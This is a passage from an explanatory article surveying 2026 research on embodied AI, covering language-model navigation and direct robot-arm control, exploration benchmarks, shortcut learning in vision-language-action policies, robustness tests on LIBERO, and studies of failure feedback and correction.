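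*Butter-Bench* similarly includes a score that overstates map-reading ability. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on reaching the kitchen in short hops, but Sharrock and colleagues examined the routes and found that models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, through the walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot had accidentally drifted around the corner, which put the kitchen within range.

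### Finding the way with four commands

Those models all predate the autumn of 2026, and newer ones are much better at navigating. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, gave 14 models two tools in simulated buildings. One returns a single picture from a forward-facing camera, and the other carries out a short list of movements: forward, left, right or stop. Some tasks also let the model tilt the camera. The model gets no map, no position and no signal when it bumps into something, and it decides when to look.

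The researchers compared these models with systems trained specifically for navigation and with one person using the same two tools. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for four of the six benchmarks.

| | Following directions (R2R-CE) | Following longer directions (RxR-CE) | Finding an object (HM3D v2) | Answering questions about a building (HM-EQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 42 | 65 | 60 |
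| GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 89 | 91 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 74 | 88 | 81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 79 | 87 | 79 |
| Best trained system listed | 77 | 77 | 83 | 77 |
| One person | 94 | 83 | 89 | 87 |

Three general-purpose models therefore match or beat the best specialists on most of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra beats the human tester on two. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained systems' scores come from the full benchmarks and the others from fixed samples of 100 episodes. Zhou and colleagues also can't rule out that the companies trained their models on these benchmarks. But the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra is large, and Astra learned to navigate without anyone redesigning the interface for it.

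In *HumanCLAW*, GPT-5.5 also stopped within a metre of the target in 15.5% of episodes. Here it found objects 65% of the time, with a similar one-metre limit. The houses and the definitions of success differ, but such a large gap between similar tasks must be due in large part to the body and the interface. A model steering a camera in fixed steps has no arms to catch on furniture, and it can take another look at any time.

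A model's performance also depends on how much freedom it has. Some older systems follow a fixed procedure that decides when to consult the model and what to do with its answer. Zhou and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5 into two of these, and its score for following directions fell from 82% on its own to 65% in one and 69% in the other. GPT-5.5 did slightly better inside them than on its own. The same pattern held for extra navigation tools. Software that suggests where to go next raised a small Qwen model's score from 5% to 43%, but did almost nothing for the strongest models when they had to use it for every move. Opus 5.5 scored 88% when it could choose between the suggestions and its own steps, and also had software that maps the building and estimates the robot's position.

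Of 44 episodes in which Opus 5.5 failed to follow directions, 15 involved a wrong turn or target and another 15 involved stopping in the wrong place. These counts are approximate because Zhou and colleagues used a model to help sort the failures, and no person checked the results independently.

The researchers then put the same interface on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, and tried 31 hand-designed tasks. They describe the results but give no success rate. The robot could check a condition before deciding where to go, picked out a person by their white shoes, and completed some routes that involved coming back.

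The Go2 also got stuck in a doorway. Its body extends behind its camera, and the model turned when the camera had cleared the door frame, which wedged the robot's rear end. The same models had done well in simulation, where no body trailed behind the camera. Another failure occurred because the software reported how far the robot was supposed to have turned rather than how far it had actually turned. If the robot turned 70 degrees after a command for 90, the model continued with a heading that was 20 degrees off.

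That second fault seems fairly easy to fix, since a robot's motion sensors routinely measure rotation. The doorway problem is harder to fix. An engineer could add "your body extends behind the camera" to the instructions, much as *Butter-Bench* told its models that their robot had wheels, but nobody can list every such fact in advance. The Go2 also had trouble counting things across several views and telling similar places apart when it returned to them, and neither a gyroscope nor an added instruction would solve those problems.

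### Moving the arm directly

Until recently, a general-purpose model could plan a robot arm's task but needed a separate controller to carry it out. In autumn 2026, several teams let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the arm directly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra averaged a 22.5% success rate on the RoboDojo benchmark, about three percentage points above the best publicly listed policy, without training on the benchmark's demonstrations. In one episode, a test tube in one gripper blocked the camera's view of the rack, so Astra moved the other arm to get a view from its wrist camera. The models in *HumanCLAW* failed to make this kind of check.

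Its lead came from open-ended tasks and unfamiliar situations. It did worse than the trained policy on tasks that needed precision, memory or many steps, and scored below 5% on some tasks where a trained policy scored above 20%. The result for memory may depend on the benchmark. Astra succeeded on 737 of 800 simulated tasks designed to test memory (92.1%), according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). The best entry on the public leaderboard scored 60.8%. People, using a different interface, scored 90.5%.

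The simulator in that test pauses each time Astra decides what to do, an average of 9.5 times per task, whereas real objects keep moving while a model decides. In the navigation study, Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed 25 model calls and 66 seconds per route, or between two and three seconds per call. That is fast enough for putting a tube in a rack but too slow for catching one, and about ten times slower than the 250-millisecond cycle of Google's on-device action model.

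*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared Astra's direct control with systems in which Astra reviews or guides a trained controller, and the combined systems scored higher in several of the handling studies. On the memory tasks, however, a system that used Astra only as a planner scored 79.1%, 13 points below direct control, although the two systems also differed in other ways. Most of this work is a few weeks old, and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) cautions that the first reports each emphasise particular benchmarks and so give only a partial picture.

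### Cupboards that nobody opened

Nearly all of these tasks give the robot the information it needs or put it in plain view. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) has ten tasks in which the robot must find that information itself. A simulated arm on wheels works in a kitchen, where the target may be in a closed cupboard, the label may be on the bottom of a mug, or the robot may have to weigh several parcels on a balance to find the odd one. The model controls both the arm and the base, can make up to 200 decisions, and presses a button to mark the task as finished.

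Five models each played 500 episodes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 13.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 11.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2.0%. None of the models ever succeeded at searching a dark kitchen with a lamp. Astra nearly always ended up pressing the button, but the task was complete only 27% of the times it did.

The arm wasn't the main problem. Liu and colleagues tested the three best models on individual skills, such as picking up an object or turning a cube, and gave them the information they would otherwise have had to find. They succeeded in 72% to 81% of attempts. The researchers then traced each failure in the full tasks to the first error that the model didn't repair:

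| Cause of failure (% of failures) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never got the information it needed | 43 | 43 | 46 |
| Had the information but decided wrongly | 23 | 31 | 25 |
| Chose the right action but did it badly | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Disturbed something else | 13 | 7 | 12 |

The missing object was usually in a cupboard, drawer or box that the model had seen, typically at least five times, but never opened. The limit of 200 decisions may explain some of these cases, because the models can see how many decisions they have left, and one that is running out may leave a cupboard shut to save them. But models also packed parcels before weighing them and sorted cubes before looking at every side, which were mistakes of committing too early. When Liu and colleagues hid more of the objects, success dropped by 8 to 10 points, and all the extra failures were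 cases of missing information.

The models also caused spills while exploring. Some mugs had balls inside, which rolled onto the floor when the models tipped the mugs to read the labels underneath. The scene included an empty bowl to put the balls in, but the models used it in only 2 to 8 of their 50 episodes. Four of 38 attempts to recover a loose ball succeeded. In a real kitchen, the same failure would be hazardous if the mug held hot soup.

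One of the ten tasks is similar to a Lockbox. A chain of sliding bolts holds a lid shut, and in some episodes a cover hides which bolt blocks which, so the model has to pull the bolts to find out. Astra opened the box in 96.4% of covered episodes and 94.4% of uncovered ones, which suggests that the newest models don't necessarily get stuck the way GPT-4o did. Opus 5.5 opened it in 94.4% of uncovered episodes but only 36.8% of covered ones. In 12 of its 26 failures, it pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan.

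There are also signs that the models learn during an episode. Astra succeeded half the time when its only task was to open a drawer or cupboard. In the full tasks, it opened 90% of those it tried, and it needed fewer than half as many decisions. Liu and colleagues suggest that by then it had got used to the controls. If they are right, the model learned from moving the arm, without any further training.

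Training on recordings of another system's practice didn't have the same benefit. Liu and colleagues also trained π0.5, the action model from the lemon example, on 5,000 recordings of a scripted robot doing these tasks by searching, testing and then acting. The model opened the puzzle box in 2% of attempts and failed every attempt at the other tasks. The test kitchens looked different from those in the recordings, and the model has no memory of earlier steps, so after it shuts an empty drawer, it has no record of having searched it.

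## Controlled changes that show what trained robot policies have learned

Researchers can use kinematic isolation to find out what a policy has learned. They change one fact about the scene or the instruction, without requiring any movement the policy hasn't practised, and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses this method in a benchmark called BeTTER. The benchmark has ten simulated tasks, such as packing a lunch, tidying a desk and stacking plates, and 60 variations on them. People demonstrated each task by teleoperation, and software adapted the demonstrations to new positions and objects. The researchers trained three VLAs on the resulting data: π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5, from BeingBeyond, a company involved in the study.

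### Words that trigger movements

The test where GR00T-N1.6 reached down in response to the word "red" was part of a coffee-making task. The robot has to pick one of two objects, placed one above the other. The table shows how often each model reached for the correct object, as a percentage.

| | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (now on top) | "Blue" (now at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
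| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The bottom object is always further down, so a policy that merely links "bottom" to a downward reach will always be right. GR00T's perfect scores for "top" and "bottom" therefore don't show that it understands those words. Only the colour instructions can distinguish this shortcut from understanding.

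Being-H0.5 uses a different shortcut and goes for the top object. It scored 95% on "red" but no better than guessing on "blue", so testing only "red" would have made it seem to understand colour well.

π0.5 often stopped before reaching either object. The researchers suggest that the word "red" pushed the arm down while the picture pushed it up, and that the two signals cancelled out. They didn't test this explanation.

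They also don't say how many attempts they made. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per instruction. If so, GR00T's true success rate for "red" could be as high as about 25%, still well below chance, while all four of π0.5's scores could result from guessing.

The researchers froze GR00T's vision encoder and language model during this training, because updating them on so few recordings made GR00T forget much of what it had learned before. The training therefore can't have erased whatever those parts represented about colour, and the shortcut must have formed in the layers that turn their output into movement.

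### Steps in a new order

In a fast-food task, the recordings showed the robot packing a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. The test instruction was to pack the fries and then the drink.

| Success rate (%) | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| Being-H0.5 | 65 | 40 | 0 |

Success rates were 42.5 to 52.5 percentage points lower than the average for the two familiar orders. The robots tended to reach for the burger, which had come first in every recording.

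This test controls the movements less strictly than the coffee task does. The models had not mastered even the familiar orders, and no recording showed the arm going from the fries to the drink. But neither problem explains why a robot would start with a burger that was not in the order.

In a related test, the researchers changed the number of burgers. Every recording began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one before the fries, so a single burger on the table always meant that the fries came next. When the researchers started with one burger and left the instruction unchanged, the models skipped it and went for the fries. This is a case of causal confusion, like the car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on. The picture probably contained enough information to avoid the mistake, because any burger already packed should have been visible in the container.

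### Lookalike objects

The researchers also replaced a red apple with a red block in the same position. The policies often grasped the block, but π0.5 correctly left it alone in 85% of attempts. It must therefore have represented more than the object's colour and position.

π0.5 did worse on a cluttered desk, where the robot had to throw away rubbish such as crumpled napkins and leave useful things such as a computer mouse. In new arrangements, all three models often grasped things they should have left. The researchers measured this as the share of grasps aimed at the wrong object and excluded attempts in which the robot grasped nothing. The measure therefore gives a policy no credit for stopping when it is unsure.

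### The lemon and the mangosteen

The lemon-packing arm comes from the same study, in which the researchers trained π0.5 on 100 teleoperated recordings, 25 for each of four set-ups. In two set-ups the instruction was to put the lemon into the basket, and in the other two it was to put in all the fruit, a lemon and a mangosteen.

The policy was very sensitive to position. When the researchers moved a fruit somewhere new, the arm instead reached for a spot where a different object had been in training. In all later tests, they therefore kept the fruit at familiar positions and varied only which fruit was present. The table shows the results for the instruction to pack all the fruit.

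| | Mangosteen on table | Mangosteen in basket | No mangosteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lemon on table** | Packs both | Packs the lemon and stops | Packs the lemon, then grasps at air |
| **Lemon in basket** | Freezes or skips the lemon | Stays still | Moves back and forth or grasps at air |
| **No lemon** | Packs the mangosteen | Stays still | Grasps at air |

The robot acted sensibly in five of the nine cases. The bottom-right case has no fruit to pack. The robot was clearly using its camera rather than replaying a memorised sequence, because it went straight to the mangosteen when there was no lemon, and stopped after packing the lemon when the mangosteen was already in the basket.

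The failures with the lemon already in the basket are harder to explain. The researchers attribute them to conflicting cues that stalled the policy, because the picture matched the middle of the task while the arm's resting position matched the start. But lemon-only recordings probably also ended with a lemon in the basket and a mangosteen on the table, so the policy may have stopped because the scene matched a completed task.

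The policy could learn to identify the task from the tablecloth instead of the instruction, because the lemon-only recordings all had a blue cloth and the others all had a green one. Swapping the cloths while keeping the instructions the same would show whether the policy relied on the cloth or the instruction.

This trial shows that such failures can also occur outside simulators. However, it involved one arm, one policy and one pair of fruits, and the study lists typical outcomes rather than success rates. The policy was trained on only 25 recordings of each set-up, always with both fruits present, so it had little chance to learn that one might be missing. A larger and more varied set of recordings might have prevented the air grasp.

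### Why scores on LIBERO are so high

All three VLAs score about 97% to 99% on LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for this kind of model. The BeTTER researchers built another policy to find out how much pre-training matters. It scored 97.4% on LIBERO with no pre-training on robot data, 96.3% after pre-training on robot recordings, and 97.2% after pre-training on both robot recordings and image-and-text data.

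Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that each LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as in training. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore learn everything it needs from LIBERO's own recordings, and pre-training adds almost nothing.

Pre-training improved results modestly on Calvin, which uses an unfamiliar scene. The policy finished an average of 3.67 of the five tasks without pre-training, 3.86 after pre-training on robot recordings, and 4.09 after pre-training on both kinds of data. The policy without pre-training still finished about 90% as many tasks as the best version.

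### Moving the camera and the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks, one at a time, to test how narrow the learned skills are. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and for OpenVLA-OFT before and after extra training on more than 20,000 varied recordings. The last column is a newer policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

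| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | Newer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |

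On the original LIBERO tasks, π0 scored 94.2% and this version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.6%. Both performed fairly well with new lighting and backgrounds but badly with a new camera position or starting pose.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. They moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, or around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. The scene looks very different from 75 degrees to the side, and a policy trained from a single viewpoint has no data on how images from that angle relate to its movements.

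Extra recordings nearly solved the camera problem but not the starting-pose problem. The newer policy did much better on starting poses because it described movements relative to what the robot currently sees rather than in fixed room coordinates. Engineers therefore reduced both problems without letting the robot practise.

Fei and colleagues found that two changes together reduced success by more than expected from their separate effects. A real kitchen may have a new table, a new camera angle and new lighting at once, so tests that change one thing at a time probably underestimate how badly a policy will do there.

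*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) grades similar changes by severity and includes GR00T-N1.7, a later version of Nvidia's model. As noise in the gripper's position increased over three levels, success fell from 59.5% to 33.5% and then 16.5%. Over three levels of brightness change, success was 62%, 66.5% and 61%. These results fit the BeTTER study's claim that policies rely heavily on proprioception, though such noise would to some extent reduce the success of any robot that relies on its gripper's position.

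The policies do use the camera images, however. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three of the models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

### Instructions that a policy doesn't need

Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction had surprisingly little effect on robot policies. A policy might cope with new wording because it understands language well or because it ignores language, so they removed the instruction. On the LIBERO tasks that involve picking out an object, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. It did much worse only on the longest tasks.

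They then changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

Zhou and colleagues found the same thing with a bottle of salad dressing. When the instruction was "xxx", the robot still picked up the salad dressing. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it grasped at air. But nobody had trained the robots to refuse a meaningless instruction, and a robot that has only seen one job done in a scene has some reason to guess that job. The tomato sauce test is better evidence because it has a correct response that the robot could physically carry out.

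If every training scene comes with only one instruction, the instruction adds no information that the image doesn't already contain. A policy trained by imitation can then match the recorded actions without using the instruction, however good its language model is. This failure becomes visible only when someone gives the policy a different instruction for the same scene.

But policies don't always ignore the words. In *LIBERO-MOR*, increasingly severe typing errors reduced GR00T-N1.7's success from 61% to 42.5%, so the text must have had some influence. Words also had a strong influence in the coffee task, though sometimes the wrong one.

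The headline drop in success rates that Zhou and colleagues report, from above 90% to 0%, occurred in the worst cases. The average over all kinds of change is much higher. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a policy that scored 93% on reworded instructions and 72% on changed objects, but only 18% on new positions and 21% on new tasks. It also reports that π0.5 averaged 53% over the same four kinds of change. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces a separate benchmark, also found large differences between kinds of change. The best model it tested, again π0.5, scored 64.0% on new combinations of familiar positions and 21.2% on new combinations of familiar tasks.

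### What robot training does to a VLM's knowledge

Most VLAs start as VLMs that can easily tell a tomato from a soup tin. When a VLA fails to act on that distinction, robot training may have erased the knowledge, or the knowledge may survive but the movement layers don't use it.

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) report evidence for the first explanation. They trained the VLM Qwen3-VL on robot recordings alone, then asked it whether particular objects were in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. The score still fell steeply when they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary image-and-text data.

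Random yes-or-no answers would score far higher than 0.04%, so a loss of object recognition alone can't explain the result. More likely, the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it may still have been able to recognise objects.

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko et al., 2026) avoided this problem by having the models answer by moving a robot arm. The robot faces two pictures, such as a happy face and a sad one, and has to put a cube on the one that matches the instruction. The researchers asked 1,720 questions in 12 categories, and repeated each one with the pictures swapped.

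OpenVLA is a useful case because the researchers also tested Prismatic, the VLM from which its developers built it. Prismatic answered in words.

| Correct answers (%) | Prismatic (VLM) | OpenVLA (VLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 96 | 89 |
| Shapes | 85 | 64 |
| Emotions | 82 | 48 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 |

OpenVLA handled colours well, so it could place the cube, but it did no better than chance on most other subjects. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) also found that OpenVLA kept its knowledge of colour but got worse in almost every other area. The suggested reason is that robot recordings often involve colours but contain hardly any traffic signs.

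The comparison between words and actions isn't always fair. PaliGemma, the VLM behind π0, scored about 50% in every category, including colours, where π0 scored 86%. π0 is very unlikely to have learned all its colours from arm movements, so PaliGemma probably scored low because of the question format, and its scores can't show what π0 lost.

Kachaev and colleagues also looked for the missing knowledge inside the VLAs by training a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from each layer's activity. For π0, the classifier reached 65% accuracy on the best layer of the VLM part but only 55% on the best layer of the part that generates movement, where chance is 50%. For OpenVLA, the figures were 69% and 65%. So some of the knowledge survives training but is weaker in the part that generates movement. GR00T's failure with "red" also supports this second explanation, since its language and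 vision parts were frozen, although Nvidia's earlier training could already have changed them.

Magma, another VLA, is an exception, scoring 94% on celebrities, 80% on traffic signs and 77% on living things. Its developers trained it on image-and-text data alongside robot data, which suggests that this kind of loss is avoidable. But two other models with mixed training, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1, scored much closer to chance, so mixed training isn't enough. *Actions as Language* (2025) points out that engineers have to find the right ratio of web data to robot data through many training runs and robot tests.

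Another approach is to keep a frozen copy of the VLM alongside the one being trained and let the trained copy draw on it. Yu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and raised the average success rate on SimplerEnv from 52.5% to 58.4%. The gain is modest, perhaps because tasks like putting a carrot on a plate require little general knowledge.

### Small models and blurry pictures

The BeTTER researchers blame the failures in their tests on the small models and low-resolution images that keep a VLA fast. They imitated those compromises on InternVL-3.5 and tested its spatial reasoning, its planning, and its ability to locate places in a picture. The larger general-purpose models in the last two rows are for comparison.

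| Model | Locating places | Spatial relations | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5, 8 billion parameters | 27.5 | 75.0 | 40.8 |
| InternVL-3.5, 2 billion parameters | 6.0 | 60.2 | 33.4 |
| The 2-billion model after mixed training | 29.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| The same with one 224-pixel image | 7.5 | 52.4 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 71.9 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.7 | 64.3 | 41.3 |

Shrinking the model lowered all three scores, and mixed training on spatial and robot data restored only its ability to locate places.

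GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about as badly at locating places as the most restricted version of InternVL, although they are far more capable. A low score on that test can therefore have causes other than a small model or a blurry image, such as too little training in giving coordinates.

Resolution also can't explain the weak planning, because planning scores were identical with and without the restriction. Since none of this involved a robot, a more direct experiment would be to train π0.5 or GR00T on the same recordings with sharper images and repeat the coffee task.

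The computer-vision conference ECCV has since accepted a revised version of the study, *BeTTER* (2026). The revised abstract reports the same kinds of failure and calls for better training strategies, but it no longer mentions architectural bottlenecks.

### Newer policies on the same tests

Several teams have since built policies that do much better on LIBERO-PRO. They mostly test them on its two hardest changes, which *Harness VLA* (2026) describes. One changes the instruction to specify a different object or goal, and the other swaps or rearranges the objects while the instruction stays the same.

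*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an overall score of 45.0% over 800 attempts, compared with 11.0% for π0.5 and 0.3% for π0. The improvement is largest for redirected instructions, where π0.5 succeeded 1% to 2% of the time and the new policy 31% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks.

Memory helps when objects move. *PREM* (2026) added a memory to π0.5, which raised its average score for changed positions from 25.7% to 43.1%. The same addition raised the score on standard LIBERO only from 96.9% to 98.7%, so most of the benefit doesn't show up on that benchmark.

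The best of these results come from having a separate planner direct the VLA. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a VLA on its own scored 50.0%. With a 9-billion-parameter planner, the score was 18.1% before the planner was trained for this role and 71.0% afterwards. With a planner three times the size, the score was 57.9% without an external memory and 74.0% with one. An untrained planner can therefore make a robot perform much worse, presumably by giving the VLA instructions it can't use.

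Handling changes that affect only how the image looks is close to solved. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports a 93.7% success rate for a version of π0.5 on the noise, lighting and background changes from LIBERO-Plus. But even a 74% success rate on LIBERO-PRO means the robot fails about one attempt in four after someone swaps two objects or asks for a different object, even though the scenes are built from the same parts as its training recordings.

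## Experiments that give the model physical feedback

If robots fail because their models have never interacted with the world, letting the models interact with it should fix the failures. Several teams have tried this, and their robots usually improved. But a robot that practises also collects extra data, typically at the same table where researchers will later test it, and another hundred demonstrations recorded there might have helped just as much.

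A fair test needs two copies of the same model. To find out whether practice matters during training, researchers should give both copies the same amount of data from the same scenes but let only one choose the actions. The gondola kitten experiment came close to this design. To find out whether feedback matters while the robot is working, researchers should give both copies the same number of attempts and hide the results from one.

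Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind copied the kitten design with game-playing programs in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. One program played an Atari game and learned from the results, while another learned from the same experience but never chose a move. In most games the passive program played much worse. A passive learner can overrate a move that the active one rarely makes, and it can't correct the mistake by trying the move itself.

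So acting can provide something that an equal amount of data doesn't. However, both programs started with no knowledge, whereas a robot's model starts with much knowledge from text and pictures. Few robot studies include such a close comparison.

### Letting the world correct a planner

Google's SayCan (2022) was an early attempt to correct a language model's plan using information from the physical world. The language model rates how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step. Another model uses camera images to estimate the chance that the robot could complete each skill from where it is, and SayCan multiplies the rating by this estimate.

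Suppose someone spills a drink and asks a robot for help. The language model might rate "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the robot might have a 10% chance of picking one up and a 90% chance of finding one. SayCan multiplies each rating by the chance of success, giving 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly 84% of the time, compared with 67% without the camera-based estimates of success.

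SayCan listed each step as completed whether or not it had worked. Inner Monologue, another Google project from 2022, addressed this by giving the planner written reports on whether the last step succeeded, what objects were visible and what people nearby said. If a sponge slipped out of the gripper, the planner would receive a report that the pick-up had failed and could order another attempt. The reports helped most when the researchers deliberately disturbed the robot.

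Neither project trained its language model on physical experience. The models' knowledge still came from text, and they planned better because they had current information.

### What a planner needs to know after a failure

Current models can read such reports and still repeat the same mistake. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined what kind of feedback helps, using EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The experiment changed only the message after a failure and kept the model, the pictures and the available actions the same.

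One feedback message repeated the failed result, such as the object not being in the container, while the other gave the cause, such as the gripper closing too early. Repeating the result helped little. When the model received the cause, success rose from 22% to 28% for RoboBrain2.5-4B, from 20% to 27% for MiMo-Embodied-7B and from 20% to 24% for InternVL3-8B.

Gains of four to seven points are too small to support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that repeating an outcome does not change a model's later decisions and that only an explicit cause enables correction. Even if each figure came from 300 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for a six-point rise would run from about −1 to 13 points. All three models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they still failed more than 70% of the tasks after being told what went wrong.

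The finding fits the behaviour of the robot vacuum that kept receiving the same docking error. Another report that an action failed gives a planner no reason to prefer any particular alternative. Outside an experiment, a robot has to work out the cause of a failure itself.

### Making failures on purpose

Ordinary demonstrations contain few failures, so they provide little material for learning to diagnose one. Pan and colleagues built that material in simulators, starting from successful recordings of 350 tasks:

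1. They cut each recording into subtasks, such as reaching a cupboard or gripping a cup, and copied the simulator's state just before one of them.
2. They changed one thing and ran the subtask again. The robot might stop in the wrong place, find its route blocked, grip at the wrong height, close its hand at the wrong moment, face a half-open drawer, lack a necessary earlier step or go for the wrong one of two bowls.
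3. They kept the attempt only if it failed, if the failure was visible in the pictures or the robot's log, and if the robot could still recover.
4. They ran a recovery from the failed state, without resetting the scene, and had a language model describe it as a detailed plan.

Since the researchers introduced the fault, they know the cause. They describe it using only what a robot could observe, such as "the gripper closed above the target", and leave out hidden simulator settings. Filtering left 148,415 simulated runs.

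Like DAgger's data, the recordings cover situations that follow a mistake. But the researchers chose the mistakes instead of recording the ones a policy makes, as DAgger does.

They used the runs to train Embodied-Corrector, a VLM that reviews each subtask. It judges whether the subtask worked, identifies the cause of any failure, decides what to do next and writes detailed instructions. The model first learns to judge subtasks and identify causes, then learns to plan from correct diagnoses. On a real job, however, it has to plan from its own diagnoses, which may be wrong.

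To prepare it for this, the researchers have the model write a plan from its own diagnosis and then score each word *v* of the plan:

score(v) = P(v | correct diagnosis) − P(v | own diagnosis).

Suppose the model misdiagnoses a half-open drawer as fully open. If the word "pull" has a 10% probability under that diagnosis and 60% under the correct one, it gets a score of +0.5, and training makes it more likely. Training makes words with negative scores less likely, but more gently where the model's predictions are uncertain, because the scores there are noisier.

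The corrector itself learns without acting, from failures that other software caused, and supplies feedback only once it is in use.

### Did the corrector help?

The researchers started from RynnBrain-8B, a VLM. The table shows its results on new failures before and after training, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. In each cell, the left figure is for navigation and the right is for handling objects.

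| Correct answers (%) | Did the step work? | Why did it fail? | What should come next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B, untrained | 24 / 32 | 14 / 19 | 23 / 32 |
| RynnBrain-8B, trained | 80 / 81 | 58 / 55 | 73 / 65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 / 58 | 40 / 43 | 73 / 65 |

The untrained model did worse than chance on a yes-or-no question. It may have assumed that steps had worked or given answers in an unusable form. GPT-5.5 chose the next step as well as the trained model did, which is also odd because it was much worse at saying whether the last step had worked, and that should largely determine the choice. The trained model's advantage may partly come from having practised on questions in exactly this format.

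The trained model also improved on EB-ALFRED, which uses a different format, rising from an average of 30% to about 66%. This doesn't prove that the failures in the training data caused the improvement, because the data also included general planning examples. The experiment lacks a control, which would be a copy of RynnBrain trained on the same general examples and an equal amount of successful robot recordings.

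Another experiment tested whether the corrections improve a robot's behaviour. GPT-5.5 wrote programs that called functions such as detecting an object or moving the gripper to a position, and a corrector reviewed the result after each program ran. Only the corrector varied. Over ten test conditions in simulation, success averaged 55.0% with untrained RynnBrain as the corrector and 68.9% with the trained version, which is the 13.9-point gain that Pan and colleagues highlight. But GPT-5.5 scored 65.2% when it corrected itself. Compared with that, the trained corrector added only 3.7 points, and the untrained one lowered success by about ten points, so bad feedback can evidently be worse than letting a good planner rely on its own observations.

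The corrector also helped VLAs that it could only instruct in words. In a simulated kitchen, π0.5's success rate on multi-step tasks rose from 7.1% to 12.5% for tasks it had trained on and from 1.2% to 7.3% for new ones. With 800 attempts per condition, the gains are unlikely to be chance, but the robot still failed about nine times in ten. Success fell on one-step tasks. The VLA already knew the short instructions for these tasks, and the corrector replaced them with unfamiliar wording.

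The results on a real arm are more encouraging. The arm attempted five tabletop tasks, such as stacking a Rubik's cube on a block, 20 times each. Correction raised average success from 45% to 62% for π0.5 and from 51% to 70% for another VLA, LingBot-VLA. The 95% confidence interval for π0.5's improvement is about 3 to 31 percentage points.

Correction gives the arm a diagnosis, shorter instructions and a prompt to repeat the failed subtask. The real-arm trial compared only full correction and no correction, so it can't show which of the three helped. A third condition that repeated the original instruction after each failure would have shown how much of the gain came from trying again.

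### Practice on real robots

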